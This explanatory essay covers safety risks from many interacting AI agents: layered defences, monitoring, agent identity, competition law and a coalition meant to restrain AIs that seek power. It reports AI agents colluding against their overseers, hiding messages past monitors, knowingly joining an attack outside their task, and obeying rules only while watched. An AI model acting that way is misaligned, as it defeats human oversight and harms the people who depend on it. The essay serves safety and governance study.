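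Most safety research has focused on one AI at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this focus could miss how AGI first appears. Agents that each lack general intelligence might together perform the full range of human tasks by dividing up the work and buying skills from each other. People might not notice at first, because no single agent would pass a test for AGI.

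The Google DeepMind researchers propose four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They say the layers will be robust enough if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer stops nine in ten harmful actions and failures are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if AI agents also run the monitoring and collude with the agents they monitor, two layers would fail completely, and one in 100 would get past the other two.

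Using AIs with different designs and owners could keep their failures more independent. This would help most with unintended mistakes and with habits that come from one company's training. It would not stop different AIs from making a deal that benefits them all. Separate owners also add little if they all buy the same model, and strong economic pressures favor larger firms. A regulator that wanted real variety would therefore have to look at how companies trained their models and on what data.

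Records of what agents send each other would let people investigate an incident and perhaps stop it early, but there can be too many records to read in time. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take one person 146 days. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that AIs can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible and people will have to set limits in advance. People can ask AIs to read the records, but those AIs might also collude.

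Records may also be incomplete. In an experiment described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, GPT-4 sent hidden messages past an AI overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. These models are now old and the researchers told them to hide messages, so the figures don't measure how often current agents would do so. But the experiment does show that an overseer can have every message and still miss what some of them mean.

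Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the pattern of communication between agents as well as its content. A group of agents that constantly exchanges large amounts of information, and can solve problems none of its members could solve alone, might be turning into a single system. Monitoring could reveal a gradual merger before the agents transferred much property. But a well-run team doing authorised work might look the same, so people could only use the pattern to decide where to investigate. Monitoring might also miss two AIs that reached an agreement with very little contact.

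For any of this to work, people have to know which agent did what. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the conclusions of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents includes traceable identity, auditability, multi-agent stability, interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles. It acknowledges that some principles are better developed than others, and that methods for systems of many agents are still an area of research.

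Reliable identification of AI agents could reveal that three apparently independent approvals came from instances of one model. It would also help investigators find the developer responsible for an attack. It can't show what an agent wants or whether it will keep a promise, and it could make some collusion easier, because AIs can trust each other more readily when they are sure who they are dealing with. Inspections that let AIs see each other's code could also make collusion easier, so governments may have good reason to give overseers more access to an AI than other AIs get.

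Developers can also write rules against collusion and train their models to follow them. If agents cooperate because of a habit from training, as OpenAI believes some of its agents did, changing the training could reduce this cooperation. The rules have to distinguish collusion from useful teamwork, such as two agents reviewing the same software and sharing the faults they find. A ban on contact through unapproved channels is easier to check than a ban on harmful cooperation, but it covers less. Agents may also know a rule and still break it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. An AI with goals of its own might follow the rules only while someone was watching, and one developer's rules have no effect on another developer's models.

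Competition law already addresses some collusion between companies, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that it may not cover AIs that learn to keep prices high without communicating or being told to. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 9 per cent in markets with more than one station, and by 28 per cent in markets with exactly two. The paper considers this strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude. Changes to a market can sometimes prevent such behaviour. One group of researchers found that sellers had more trouble colluding when they had to choose from a coarser set of prices.

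Authorities can also stop companies from merging, which would keep more AIs under separate ownership. But if two AIs secretly adopted a shared goal while their owners remained separate, there would be no corporate merger to block. Competition law also deals mainly with harm to customers and markets, so it might not cover an agreement between two military AIs that was far more dangerous but had no effect on prices.

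### A coalition against defectors

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposed that rules be enforced by an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people strong enough to restrain any AI that tries to seize power. Hendrycks based the idea partly on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of human groups, in which a strong man can dominate any one person but the others can band together and stop him. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would accept a ruler with a monopoly of force in return for protection.

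The coalition works only if no AI is stronger than all the others combined. With ten equal AIs, nine can easily restrain one. But if one AI has 55 per cent of the power, the others can't stop it even if they all join. In practice some will stay out. If only 70 per cent of the remaining power joins, an AI with about 41 per cent of the total can resist the coalition. Hendrycks noted that wealth and power are often very unequally distributed, which would make this limit easier to reach. A government relying on such a coalition would therefore need to stop mergers well before one AI held half of the total power.

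The members could also collude against people. Hendrycks thought a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less risky than one powerful AI, but he called the danger catastrophic if they turned on people. He wanted to make the AIs depend on people, much as reef-building corals depend on the algae that feed them. But people may have little to offer advanced AIs. Developers could design AIs that could not function without people, but AIs that escaped this requirement would be more efficient, and competition would favour them.

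To restrain one another, AI systems in a group need secure communication, ways to verify promises and enough combined force to defeat any defector. These are also most of what they would need to merge. If the systems merged, people would face a single system that they had helped make stronger than any rival.
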